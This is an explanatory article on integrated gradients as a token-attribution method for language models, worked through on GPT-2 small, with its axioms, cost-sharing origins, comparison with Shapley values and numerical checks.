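# Integrated gradients as a reference for token attribution in language models, and its limits without access to model internals

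## Tokens, gradients and three meanings of ground truth

Token attribution gives each piece of a language model's input an attribution score for how much it contributed to a particular output. People use it mostly for debugging. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, describe sentiment classifiers that learned to largely ignore the rest of a film review when it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". High attribution scores on the rating would expose the problem.

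Integrated gradients is a standard method for attributing a language model's prediction to its input tokens. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it for neural networks in general in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It adds up gradients along a path from an uninformative baseline input to the real input. This takes little compute on a small language model, and researchers sometimes treat the resulting scores as the ground truth when they judge other attribution methods. Whether they should depends on what "ground truth" means, which is hard to discuss without some idea of how a model turns a prompt into a prediction.

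### One prompt through GPT-2 small

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 in four sizes. The smallest has 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Older texts often give 117 million, the figure Radford, Wu and colleagues gave in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced the model. OpenAI later attributed the difference to an error in its original counts. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token.

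The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* is a tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting the internals of language models. Its prompt is the unfinished sentence "After John and Mary went to the store ...", which most people would continue with "Mary".

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. Radford and colleagues built the vocabulary by starting from the 256 byte values and merging sequences that often occur together, so common words end up as single tokens and rare ones as several. This prompt becomes 16 tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. A token includes the space before it, so "Hello" is token 15496 at the start of a text and 18435 after a space, according to the documentation of Hugging Face's *GPT-2*. TransformerLens also puts a start-of-text marker in front, because GPT-2 often behaves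 more stably with one. This marker adds a seventeenth position, which can receive an attribution score like any other.

The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, in a table. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* prints the table's size, 50,257 rows by 768 columns, which works out to nearly a third of the model's 124,439,808 parameters. The table doesn't encode word order, so the model adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. The two occurrences of " John" therefore enter the network as different vectors, even though they share a row in the table. The prompt is now a block of 17 × 768 = 13,056 numbers, and all later steps are arithmetic on continuous quantities.

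The block passes through 12 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes it as matching a "query" from one position against "keys" at the positions before it and drawing in the "values" that go with the best matches. The feed-forward part then transforms each position separately. Attention only reaches backwards, so only the last position, " to", can draw on the whole prompt, and the prediction comes from there.

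A team at Redwood Research traced the model's behavior on this task to 26 attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. Roughly, the heads identify the names in the sentence, detect which name occurs twice, and promote the other one. The second " John" therefore matters to the answer " Mary", which is easy to miss when judging by intuition which words are relevant.

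Finally the model compares the vector at the last position with every row of the embedding table (GPT-2 uses the same table at both ends). The result is one raw score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. To turn the logits $z$ into probabilities, the model exponentiates them and divides by the total: $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. TransformerLens prints these values at the top of the list:

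| Next token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| " Mary" | 18.09 | 70.07% |
| " the" | 15.38 | 4.67% |
| " John" | 15.35 | 4.54% |
| " them" | 15.25 | 4.11% |
| " his" | 14.84 | 2.73% |

A single logit means little on its own, because adding the same constant to all 50,257 logits leaves every probability unchanged. TransformerLens shifts the logits to average zero, so plain GPT-2 would print something other than 18.09. The shift doesn't change the differences between logits. The logit for " Mary" is 2.74 higher than the logit for " John", which makes " Mary" $e^{2.74}$, or about 15.5, times as likely. Their log-probabilities, −0.36 and −3.09, differ by the same amount, apart from rounding.

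Attribution explains a single number, the target score, which the user has to choose. It could be the logit of " Mary", its log-probability, or the difference between the logits of " Mary" and " John". The preferred choice in TransformerLens is the difference, because it separates the choice between the two names from the question of whether a name comes next at all. With the log-probability of " Mary" as the target, tokens that merely make a person likely at that position would also receive attribution. Part of the target score also doesn't depend on the prompt, because a fixed term in the model's last normalisation step raises the logit of " John" by about 1 relative to that of " Mary".

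### What a gradient measures

Suppose we raise one of the 768 numbers in the embedding of " Mary" by a tiny amount, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again. The target score changes slightly, and the gradient is the rate of that change relative to the change in the number. If the rate is 0.5, raising the number by 0.01 raises the target score by about 0.005. Each token has 768 such rates, one per number in its embedding. *GrAInS* (2025), a paper on steering language models, defines its simplest attribution score as this derivative. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes all 13,056 rates in a single backward pass, so there is no need to change the numbers one by one.

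Sundararajan and colleagues motivate the gradient by analogy with linear models. A linear model's score is a weighted sum, so each input contributes its value times its coefficient, and the contributions add up. A gradient is the closest thing a deep network has to a coefficient, but it holds only at the point where it is computed. The target score can rise steeply as a token's embedding moves away from the baseline and then level off, so the gradient at the real input can be near zero even for a token that mattered a lot. Integrated gradients therefore adds up gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the input.

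A nudged embedding also no longer corresponds to a token. The vocabulary occupies 50,257 isolated points in a 768-dimensional space, and practically every nudge lands between them. Gradients therefore describe how the model would respond to inputs that no text can produce. The mathematics still holds, but this is one reason to be careful about equating a gradient-based score with the effect of changing a word.

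### Access, and asking the model instead

White-box access to a model means being able to read its weights and internal activations and compute gradients through it, while black-box access means only being able to send it inputs and observe its outputs. Grey-box access falls between the two, but its definition varies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) includes access to sampling probabilities, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) reserves the term for investigators who have the logs, system prompts and tool traces of a deployed system. A service that returns log-probabilities with its text is therefore grey-box by the 2024 definition but arguably still black-box by the 2026 one.

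Leap, an interpretability company, argues in a post about its attribution tool against relying on a chat model's own explanation of its answer. Asking the model why it gave an answer adds tokens to the prompt, and the model generates its reply through a new run of next-token predictions. The reply may be accurate, but nothing in the procedure ties it to the computation that produced the original answer. In Leap's example, GPT-3.5 gave a wrong answer to a puzzle about what a person would expect to find in a labelled box. Leap altered the prompt piece by piece and found that the instruction to answer in one word strongly influenced the answer, which improved once Leap changed that instruction. This is an anecdote, and the post has no measurements of how often explanations differ from causes, but the argument holds without them because it is about what a self-report can guarantee. GPT-2 small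 can't be usefully asked to explain itself, because it was trained only to predict the next token of web pages and would continue a "why" question with whatever text plausibly follows it.

### Three things called ground truth

Attribution methods can disagree badly. Bastings and colleagues show a sentence from a film review in which one common method gives the token "eastwood" the highest importance, two others give it the lowest, and integrated gradients puts it in the middle. One way to resolve such disagreements is to compare each method with the right answer, or "ground truth". Researchers have used that term for several different kinds of right answer, three of which matter here.

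One meaning is the exact value of a quantity that a formula defines. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) uses the phrase this way when it measures the distance between a method's scores and "ground-truth Shapley values". A token's Shapley value is the change in the target score when that token is added, averaged over all orders in which the tokens could be added one at a time. Practical software usually only estimates this value, so its error can be measured against the exact one. If a fixed stand-in replaces every absent token, an exact calculation for the 16 tokens of the milk sentence takes one model run for each subset of them, 65,536 in all. That is slow but feasible, while the same calculation for a prompt of 100 tokens is infeasible. An exact value can be used to check the arithmetic, but it can't show that the formula was the right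 one to compute. Sarpong and Commey stress in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) that every such formula builds in choices, for instance about what it means for a token to be absent.

Others mean the measured effect of changing the input. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a university course page on attribution, uses "ground truth" for ablation, which involves removing a token, running the model again and recording how far the probability of the output falls. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) similarly grades attribution methods by the drop in log-probability. The advantage of this approach is that it observes the effect of an intervention directly, but there are many ways to intervene. Deleting " Mary" leaves "After John and went to the store", which is ungrammatical, and Sundararajan and colleagues object that a score may fall because the damaged input is unlike anything the network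 has seen. Replacing " Mary" with " Susan" keeps the sentence intact but measures the effect of one name against another. Tokens also depend on each other. Without the first " John", the second is no longer a repetition, so no single removal isolates the effect of either.

Planting an answer avoids some of this, because the researchers decide in advance which tokens the model has to use. Bastings and colleagues invent tokens that occur nowhere in a dataset, insert them into copies of real examples, and let the inserted token alone decide the label. They train a classifier on the original and altered examples together. Then they check that it scores close to 100% on test examples where only the planted token predicts the label, and that a classifier trained on the original data alone does no better than chance on them. This check is needed because, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out, a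 network will not necessarily use a correlation that has been put into the data. Even when verified, a planted answer only establishes which tokens belong at the top of the ranking. It gives no target values for the scores, and it covers simple artificial rules, not the ordinary text for which people want attributions.

Sarpong and Commey write that no ground-truth attribution exists to measure against. That seems right if they mean that "how much did this token matter?" has no single correct answer, because a formula value, a measured effect and a planted answer are answers to different questions. Integrated gradients can supply the formula value. Once the user has fixed the model, the target score, the baseline and the path, each token has one correct score, and the only remaining error is numerical. Experiments are needed to test whether those scores agree with the measured effects of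 changing tokens, or rank planted tokens highest, because the formula's properties can't settle either question.

### Why GPT-2

Computing such a reference requires white-box access, which means a model with downloadable weights, and the usual choice has been GPT-2 or a model of similar size. The reasons look mostly practical. Cho and colleagues chose GPT-2 for their teaching tool because it is well known, runs fast and has an architecture like that of later models. It is also small enough for their tool to run it in a web browser. Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, reports about ten million downloads in a month. Ready-made software is also available. Code on Bau Lab's course page loads GPT-2 together with integrated gradients in one line, using a library called Inseq. GPT-2's small size also helps with work on ground truth, because measuring effects means running the model many times,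 which is practical with GPT-2 even alongside the gradient computation.

The method does not require a small model. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) applies integrated gradients to two of Microsoft's open Phi-3 models to find which tokens in a prompt trigger signs that the model recognises a test. GPT-2 remains the convenient choice, but it is a 2019 model with no training in following instructions, so even exact scores for GPT-2 need separate evidence to show how far they apply to a current chat model.

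## The formula for integrated gradients and the axioms behind it

Sundararajan and colleagues use a tiny network with a single input to show how the gradient can be zero even though the input mattered:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. So $f$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. From a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the output rises by 1, and only $x$ could have caused the rise. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, because the curve is flat there.

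Integrated gradients instead averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

### The formula

Let $F$ be the function to explain, $x$ the input and $x'$ the baseline, both of them lists of numbers. The score of the $i$-th number is

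$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input, so as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the numbers move together along a straight line. The partial derivative is the gradient for number $i$ at that point, and the integral is its average over the line. The factor in front is the distance number $i$ moves, so the score is distance times average slope, as in the one-input example. A number with the same value in the baseline and the input always scores 0, however strongly the output depends on it.

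For the milk sentence in GPT-2 small, $F$ is the target score and $x$ contains 13,056 numbers. A token's attribution score is the sum of the 768 scores that belong to it. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of points.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the target score along the line. By the chain rule,

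$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The right side becomes the sum of all the scores, and the left side becomes $g(1) - g(0)$, so

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The derivation doesn't depend on any facts about language or what the model has learned. The scores can therefore sum exactly to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, yet still be useless as an explanation.

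For completeness to hold, Sundararajan and colleagues required only that $F$ be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Their corrected proof requires a limit on how steep $F$ can get and differentiability at almost every point of the path itself.

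Simple functions can violate the requirement about the path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two inputs are equal at every point on the line between them, and the partial derivatives don't exist where the inputs are equal, so integrated gradients is undefined there. GPT-2 doesn't have this problem because its activation function (GELU) and its other operations are smooth.

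### Six axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues started from axioms, properties that any attribution method ought to have, rather than from experiments. They did so because they could think of no test that would show whether wrong-looking scores came from the method, from the model or from altering the input. Six axioms matter for integrated gradients, and the method satisfies them all.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
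|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the baseline and the input differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score | In $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, $x$ gets 1, where the plain gradient gives 0 |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores | $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ get the same scores |
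| Linearity | The scores for $aF + bG$ are $a$ times the scores for $F$ plus $b$ times those for $G$ | The scores for the logit difference between " Mary" and " John" are the scores for " Mary" minus those for " John" |
| Dummy | An input that never affects the output gets 0 | GPT-2's attention only reaches backwards, so tokens after the position that makes the prediction get 0 |
| Completeness | The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ | If the logit difference is 2.74 for the prompt and −1 for the baseline, the scores add up to 3.74 |
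| Symmetry | If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores | For $x_1 x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), each gets 0.5 |

The two networks in the second row come from Sundararajan and colleagues, who used them to argue against two rival methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation. With baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 1), the inputs at a fraction $\alpha$ of the path from baseline to input are $3\alpha$ and $\alpha$, and both networks output $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$. This output is 0 for the first half of the path. In the second half, the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$, so integrated gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for either network. The rival methods pass finite differences back through the layers instead of gradients. The chain rule doesn't hold for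 finite differences, so these methods give the two networks different scores.

For integrated gradients, sensitivity follows from completeness and the factor in front of the integral. If only one feature differs from the baseline, that factor is 0 for all the others, so they score 0, and by completeness the score of the one that differs equals the entire change in the output. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, note that this reasoning doesn't apply to attribution methods in general.

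Symmetry rarely constrains the scores of a language model directly. GPT-2's output depends on word order, so swapping two tokens usually changes it. The axiom matters because it helps single out integrated gradients among methods that must work for every function.

### Sharing a telephone bill

The formula is older than deep learning. Economists call the underlying problem cost sharing. Several parties use a common service whose total cost depends on everyone's demand, and that cost must be divided among them. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a theory of games with so many players that no single one has any influence. *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (McLean, Pazgal and Sharkey, 2004) describes how Billera, Heath and Raanan, whose 1978 paper set internal telephone rates this way, turned the theory into a rule for pricing goods with joint costs. Integrated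 gradients are the Aumann–Shapley cost shares with the target score in place of the cost, the input numbers in place of the demands and the baseline in place of zero demand.

This literature also contains the theorem behind the claim that integrated gradients is special. Imagine the demands growing from zero to their final values along some route. At every step the total cost changes a little, and each party pays for the part of the change that comes from its own growth. This is a path method. For a path $\gamma(\alpha)$ that runs from the baseline to the input, the share of party $i$ is

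$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\, \frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

With a straight path this is the formula for integrated gradients. Completeness holds for any other path too, by the same calculus.

Conversely, Friedman (2004) proved in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* that any cost-sharing method satisfying linearity, dummy and completeness is a path method or a weighted average of path methods. The paths must be monotone, meaning that each demand only moves towards its final value. The abstract of an earlier working paper by Friedman explicitly allows a "(possibly infinite) convex combination" of paths. Including averages matters because the Shapley value is an average of path methods.

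Sundararajan and colleagues applied the theorem from cost sharing to neural networks, claiming that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this claim is false, even if "path methods" includes averages of monotone paths. In cost sharing, more demand never lowers the cost and nobody receives a negative share. A neural network's output can fall as well as rise, so an attribution method has to allow negative scores, which also allows paths that double back.

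For example, let $F = x_1 x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), and let the path detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1). On the middle leg, $x_1$ receives a score of 1. On the last leg, $x_2$ returns to 0 and receives a score of −1. The scores add up to 0, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. But $x_2$ receives a negative score even though it has the same value at both endpoints and raising it never lowers $F$ in the unit square. An average of monotone paths could not give $x_2$ a negative score here.

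Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no input get a negative score if $F$ never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards their final values. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of monotone path methods, at least for smooth functions. The result also holds for ReLU networks under further conditions. They left open whether the original axioms allow any methods other than averages over paths, when paths that double back are included.

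### Why a straight line

That still leaves infinitely many paths. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) treats choosing a path as a separate problem from dividing the credit, which its axioms settle once the path is fixed. The choice of path matters because it determines which parts of the model's behaviour affect the scores, as *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) emphasises.

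Symmetry narrows the choice of path. For $x_1 x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), we can draw the path in a square with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis. Lerma and Lucas show that the score of $x_1$ is the area under the path and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. The two areas add up to 1 for any path. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are interchangeable, they should get equal scores, and they do if the path is the diagonal, which splits the square in half.

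If the method has to respect symmetry for every function, two inputs that start equal and end equal must stay equal along the whole path. A path that bends below the diagonal and then equally far above it would also split the square in half, but for any such path, another symmetric function changes only along one of the bends and gives the two inputs unequal scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas found a gap in this argument too. Between (0, 0) and (1, 3), the two inputs end at different values, so symmetry doesn't constrain the path, and it can curve. They constructed a family of paths that are straight whenever symmetry applies and curved otherwise. They called this construction artificial and saw no reason to give up straight lines because of it.

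Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed the gap with an axiom about units, affine scale invariance. If a model takes a temperature as input, the score shouldn't depend on whether the temperature is in Fahrenheit or Celsius. For a path method, the path must then have the same shape for every baseline and input, stretched to fit between them. Symmetry makes the path from (0, 0, …, 0) to (1, 1, …, 1) a straight diagonal, so all the other paths are straight lines too. This argument applies to methods that use a single monotone path.

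Ruling out averages takes stronger assumptions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove, for instance, that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Proportionality requires each input's score to be proportional to its size when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. This is natural for investors dividing the return on a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for machine learning, and there is no obvious reason to require it of token embeddings.

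Changes of coordinates provide another argument for the straight line. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a 2024 post by an AI safety organisation, makes this argument for attribution between the hidden layers of a network. The state of a hidden layer is a vector, and the axes for describing it are largely arbitrary, so one can rotate them until one axis points from the baseline straight to the current state. All of the change now lies along that axis, which should therefore get the whole score, and the other axes nothing. A path that leaves the straight line also moves along other axes, and the post sketches a function for which these would receive a positive score. The proof sketch uses Friedman's theorem but omits non-decreasing positivity, so strictly speaking it needs that axiom too.

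The argument is weaker for tokens, because the division of a prompt into tokens isn't arbitrary, even if the axes within an embedding are. A method that switches whole tokens on and off gives the same scores however one rotates the axes inside each embedding, so this requirement doesn't exclude Shapley values computed over tokens.

Apollo Research also concedes that it has no principled way to choose the baseline. Two candidates are zero and the average state over the training data. But the average state of one layer usually doesn't produce the average state of the next, so using it as the baseline means the scores no longer add up properly from layer to layer. The uniqueness theorems don't help, because they all take the baseline as given.

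### Where the Shapley value disagrees

The Shapley value satisfies all six axioms in the table. Each order of adding the inputs is a path that moves one input at a time from its baseline value to its real one. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, picture the possible inputs as a cube with the baseline and the actual input at opposite corners. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal between them, while the Shapley value averages over paths along the edges. If each input's change is split into many small steps, each treated as a separate player, randomly ordered paths concentrate around the diagonal as the steps shrink, and for a smooth function the Shapley values approach integrated gradients.

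For ordinary inputs, integrated gradients and the Shapley value can give very different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues use $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line the inputs are $\alpha$ and $3\alpha$, so $x_1$ is always the smaller one and the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The integrated gradients scores are therefore 1 × 1 = 1 and 3 × 0 = 0. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be raised from the baseline. Raising $x_1$ first leaves the minimum at 0, and raising $x_2$ afterwards brings it to 1, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. In the other order $x_1$ gets all the credit, so each input's average is 0.5.

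| Function | Input (baseline at zero) | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ | (5, 1) | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |
| $x_1^{100}\, x_2$ | (2, 2) | ratio of 100 to 1 | equal |

The second row is from Sundararajan and Najmi, who find the result of integrated gradients "a bit more principled" because it keeps the 5:1 ratio of the inputs. (They also print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for the minimum at the input (5, 1), but with their baseline of zero the correct values are again 0.5 each.) The last row is from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who consider it fair for a factor that appears a hundred times to get a hundred times the credit.

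The minimum is the hardest case to decide. Raising $x_1$ slightly would raise the output, while raising $x_2$ would not, which favours integrated gradients. But the output would be 0 if either input were missing, which favours an equal split. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

They preferred integrated gradients for two practical reasons. It needs far fewer runs of the model, and it avoids inputs that combine parts of the original with parts of the baseline, which may be unlike anything in the training data. The second reason seems weaker for text than for images. A prompt with some tokens replaced by a filler token is odd but still a sequence of tokens, whereas the points along the straight line from baseline to input generally don't correspond to any text.

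### Is completeness worth wanting?

All of these theorems assume some form of completeness or build it into the definition of a path method. A commenter on Apollo Research's post argued that nobody needs completeness and thought no sensible method could have it. The commenter also saw no reason to care about the model's derivative at the baseline. The tentative reply was that completeness keeps scores properly normalised, that scores without any such bound hardly seem to be attributions, and that the post calls integrated gradients a "decent" method, not the correct one.

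The effects of ablating each input separately don't always add up to the total change in the output. In the example with the minimum, resetting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 1, and so does resetting $x_2$. The effects add up to 2, although the output only rose by 1. With $\max(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 1), resetting either input alone changes nothing, so the effects add up to 0. Each effect correctly measures what happens when that input alone is reset. But a method that satisfies completeness must give scores that add up to 1 in both cases, so its scores cannot all equal these effects.

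The commenter seems to have the better case for someone who wants to know whether a prediction would hold without a given token. Completeness is more useful for dividing up the change in output, as in "these three tokens account for 40% of the change", and for checking numerical error, since any completeness gap must come from the approximation. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises a broader form of this doubt about the Shapley value, which is that the mathematical properties it takes from game theory may not match what people expect of an explanation.

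### What uniqueness proves

A uniqueness theorem identifies the only method that satisfies certain axioms, but it gives no reason to accept those axioms. Sarpong and Commey write that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved several such theorems for integrated gradients, but still think it unlikely that there is a single best attribution method. They point out that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property.

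The axioms also leave out much of what people mean when they say that a model relies on a token. Implementation invariance requires that the scores not depend on a model's mechanism, so two models that compute the same function with entirely different attention heads get identical scores. Two models compute the same function only if they give the same output for every possible input vector, including the vast majority that no text can produce.

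Suppose each of two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, is 1 if its word is in the prompt and 0 if not. One model computes $x_1 x_2$ and another computes $x_1^2 x_2$. Their outputs agree for all four combinations of words, so no prompt can distinguish them, and deleting a word has the same effect in both. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5 for either model. Integrated gradients also gives 0.5 and 0.5 for the first model, but it gives 2/3 and 1/3 for the second, because the two functions differ at the fractional values between the baseline and the input.

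## Computing token scores on GPT-2

With the integral replaced by an average over $m$ points on the path, the whole calculation for the milk sentence fits into a few lines:

```
x = token embeddings of the prompt               # 17 × 768 numbers
b = baseline                                     # same shape
total = 0
for k = 1, ..., m:
    z = b + (k − 0.5)/m · (x − b)                # intermediate input
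    s = target score of the model at z           # forward pass
    total = total + gradient of s at z           # backward pass
ig = (x − b) · total / m                         # number by number
scores = sum of ig over each token's 768 numbers
gap = sum(scores) − (target score at x − target score at b)
```

Several of these lines involve choices that change the scores. One is the baseline, which many users set to all zeros.

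### Choosing the target score

The target token has to stay fixed along the whole path. GPT-2's most likely next token may change between the baseline and the prompt, but a calculation meant to explain " Mary" must use " Mary" at every point.

If the logit of " Mary" rises slightly while all other logits stay the same, its log-probability rises $1 - p$ times as fast, and its probability $p$ rises $p(1 - p)$ times as fast. At the prompt, where $p$ is 70%, these rates are 0.30 and 0.21. When $p$ is 0.1%, they are 0.999 and 0.001, so the probability hardly changes while the token is still unlikely. A rise from 0.001% to 1% adds less than 0.01 to the probability but 6.9 to the log-probability. A rise from 35% to 70% adds 0.35 to the probability and 0.69 to the log-probability.

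When the target is the probability, the scores therefore mostly reflect the part of the path where " Mary" goes from unlikely to likely. This suits a user who cares about the probability itself, and Sundararajan and colleagues explained output probabilities in their translation example. When the target is the log-probability, the scores also reflect the earlier part of the path, but much of the credit can then go to changes between probabilities too small to matter in practice.

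Attributing the difference between two tokens' logits cancels any effect that raises both equally. *Evaluation Awareness*, for example, explains the difference between the logits for the answers "Evaluation" and "Deployment". *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) applies the same idea to whole sentences, comparing the correct answer sentence with a copy that contains the wrong option. By linearity, running integrated gradients once on the difference gives the same scores as running it on each output separately and subtracting, with half the backward passes.

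For a generated passage, the usual target is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Each input token's score for the passage is then the sum of its scores for the individual generated tokens. Aswal and Hudelot keep the generated tokens fixed and vary only the prompt, so the scores divide up only the prompt's effect. Sums over longer passages tend to be larger, so Aswal and Hudelot normalise for length when the number of tokens varies.

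Sums can also hide opposing effects. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) give a model a prompt about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, and score how much each part of it favours three hobbies. The estimated Shapley values for "Palm Coast" are 1.08 for golfing, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. They add up to −0.07, so the sum would make the city look irrelevant to these hobbies. Separate scores for each output token avoid this problem but need one backward pass per output token at each step, where the sum needs only one.

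### Embeddings as the input

Gradient methods have to take the gradient with respect to the token embeddings because, as Miglani and colleagues point out, the lookup that turns token numbers into embeddings is not differentiable. A token number is only a row index in the embedding table, so the number halfway between two others belongs to an unrelated token.

GPT-2 then adds a position vector to each embedding. If the baseline includes the same position vectors, they cancel in $x - x'$, and the code can interpolate before or after the addition with the same result. If the baseline removes them as well, each score mixes the effect of a word with the effect of its position in the sentence. To score words, it is simpler to interpolate only the token embeddings and let the model add the positions as usual. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), which attributes the uncertainty of medical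 question-answering models to input tokens, also keeps the original positions while changing the embeddings.

### From 768 numbers to one score

Summing a token's 768 numbers with their signs preserves completeness. The sum is positive if the token raised the target score relative to the baseline and negative if the token lowered it.

Some authors instead take the length of the vector, which is the square root of the sum of squares. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) does this in its version of integrated gradients. Achara and colleagues use the length to rank tokens and the signed sum to check the arithmetic. A token with large numbers gets a large length even if those numbers cancel in the sum, but the length loses the sign, and the lengths don't add up to the change in the target score.

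The length also depends on the axes used to describe the embedding. For example, if an embedding has two numbers, with $x - x' = (1, 1)$ and an average gradient of $(1, -1)$, the products are 1 and −1, so the signed sum is 0 and the length is 1.41. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that the first axis points along $x - x'$, the difference becomes $(1.41, 0)$ and the gradient $(0, -1.41)$. Both products are then 0, and so is the length. The signed sum is still 0, because it is a dot product, which rotation doesn't change. Anyone who regards the axes of an embedding as arbitrary therefore has a reason to prefer the signed sum.

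Signed scores can also be combined to score larger units. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, add up the scores of the three tokens in "unmotivated" to score the word. To make their displays easier to read, they also set scores to zero if their sign disagrees with the overall prediction. The scores then no longer satisfy completeness, so any check on the total has to come before this step.

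### A worked example

A function with two inputs shows how the approximation can go wrong:

$$F(u, v) = u v^2, \quad \text{baseline } (0, 0), \quad \text{input } (1, 2)$$

On the straight path, $u = \alpha$ and $v = 2\alpha$. The derivative with respect to $u$ is $v^2 = 4\alpha^2$, and the derivative with respect to $v$ is $2uv$, which is also $4\alpha^2$. The average of $4\alpha^2$ for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is 4/3. Multiplying by the distances of 1 and 2 gives exact scores of 4/3 and 8/3. They add up to 4, which is $F(1, 2) - F(0, 0)$.

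With four steps, a program can evaluate the gradient at the right end of each step ($\alpha$ = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) or at its midpoint (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875).

| Method | Score of $u$ | Score of $v$ | Total | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.333 | 2.667 | 4 | 0 |
| Four right endpoints | 1.875 | 3.75 | 5.625 | 1.625 |
| Four midpoints | 1.3125 | 2.625 | 3.9375 | −0.0625 |

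The right-endpoint total is 41% too high, although $v$ still scores exactly twice as much as $u$. The error is visible in the completeness gap but not in the ranking or the ratio. Computing the gap takes only two extra forward passes, one at the input and one at the baseline.

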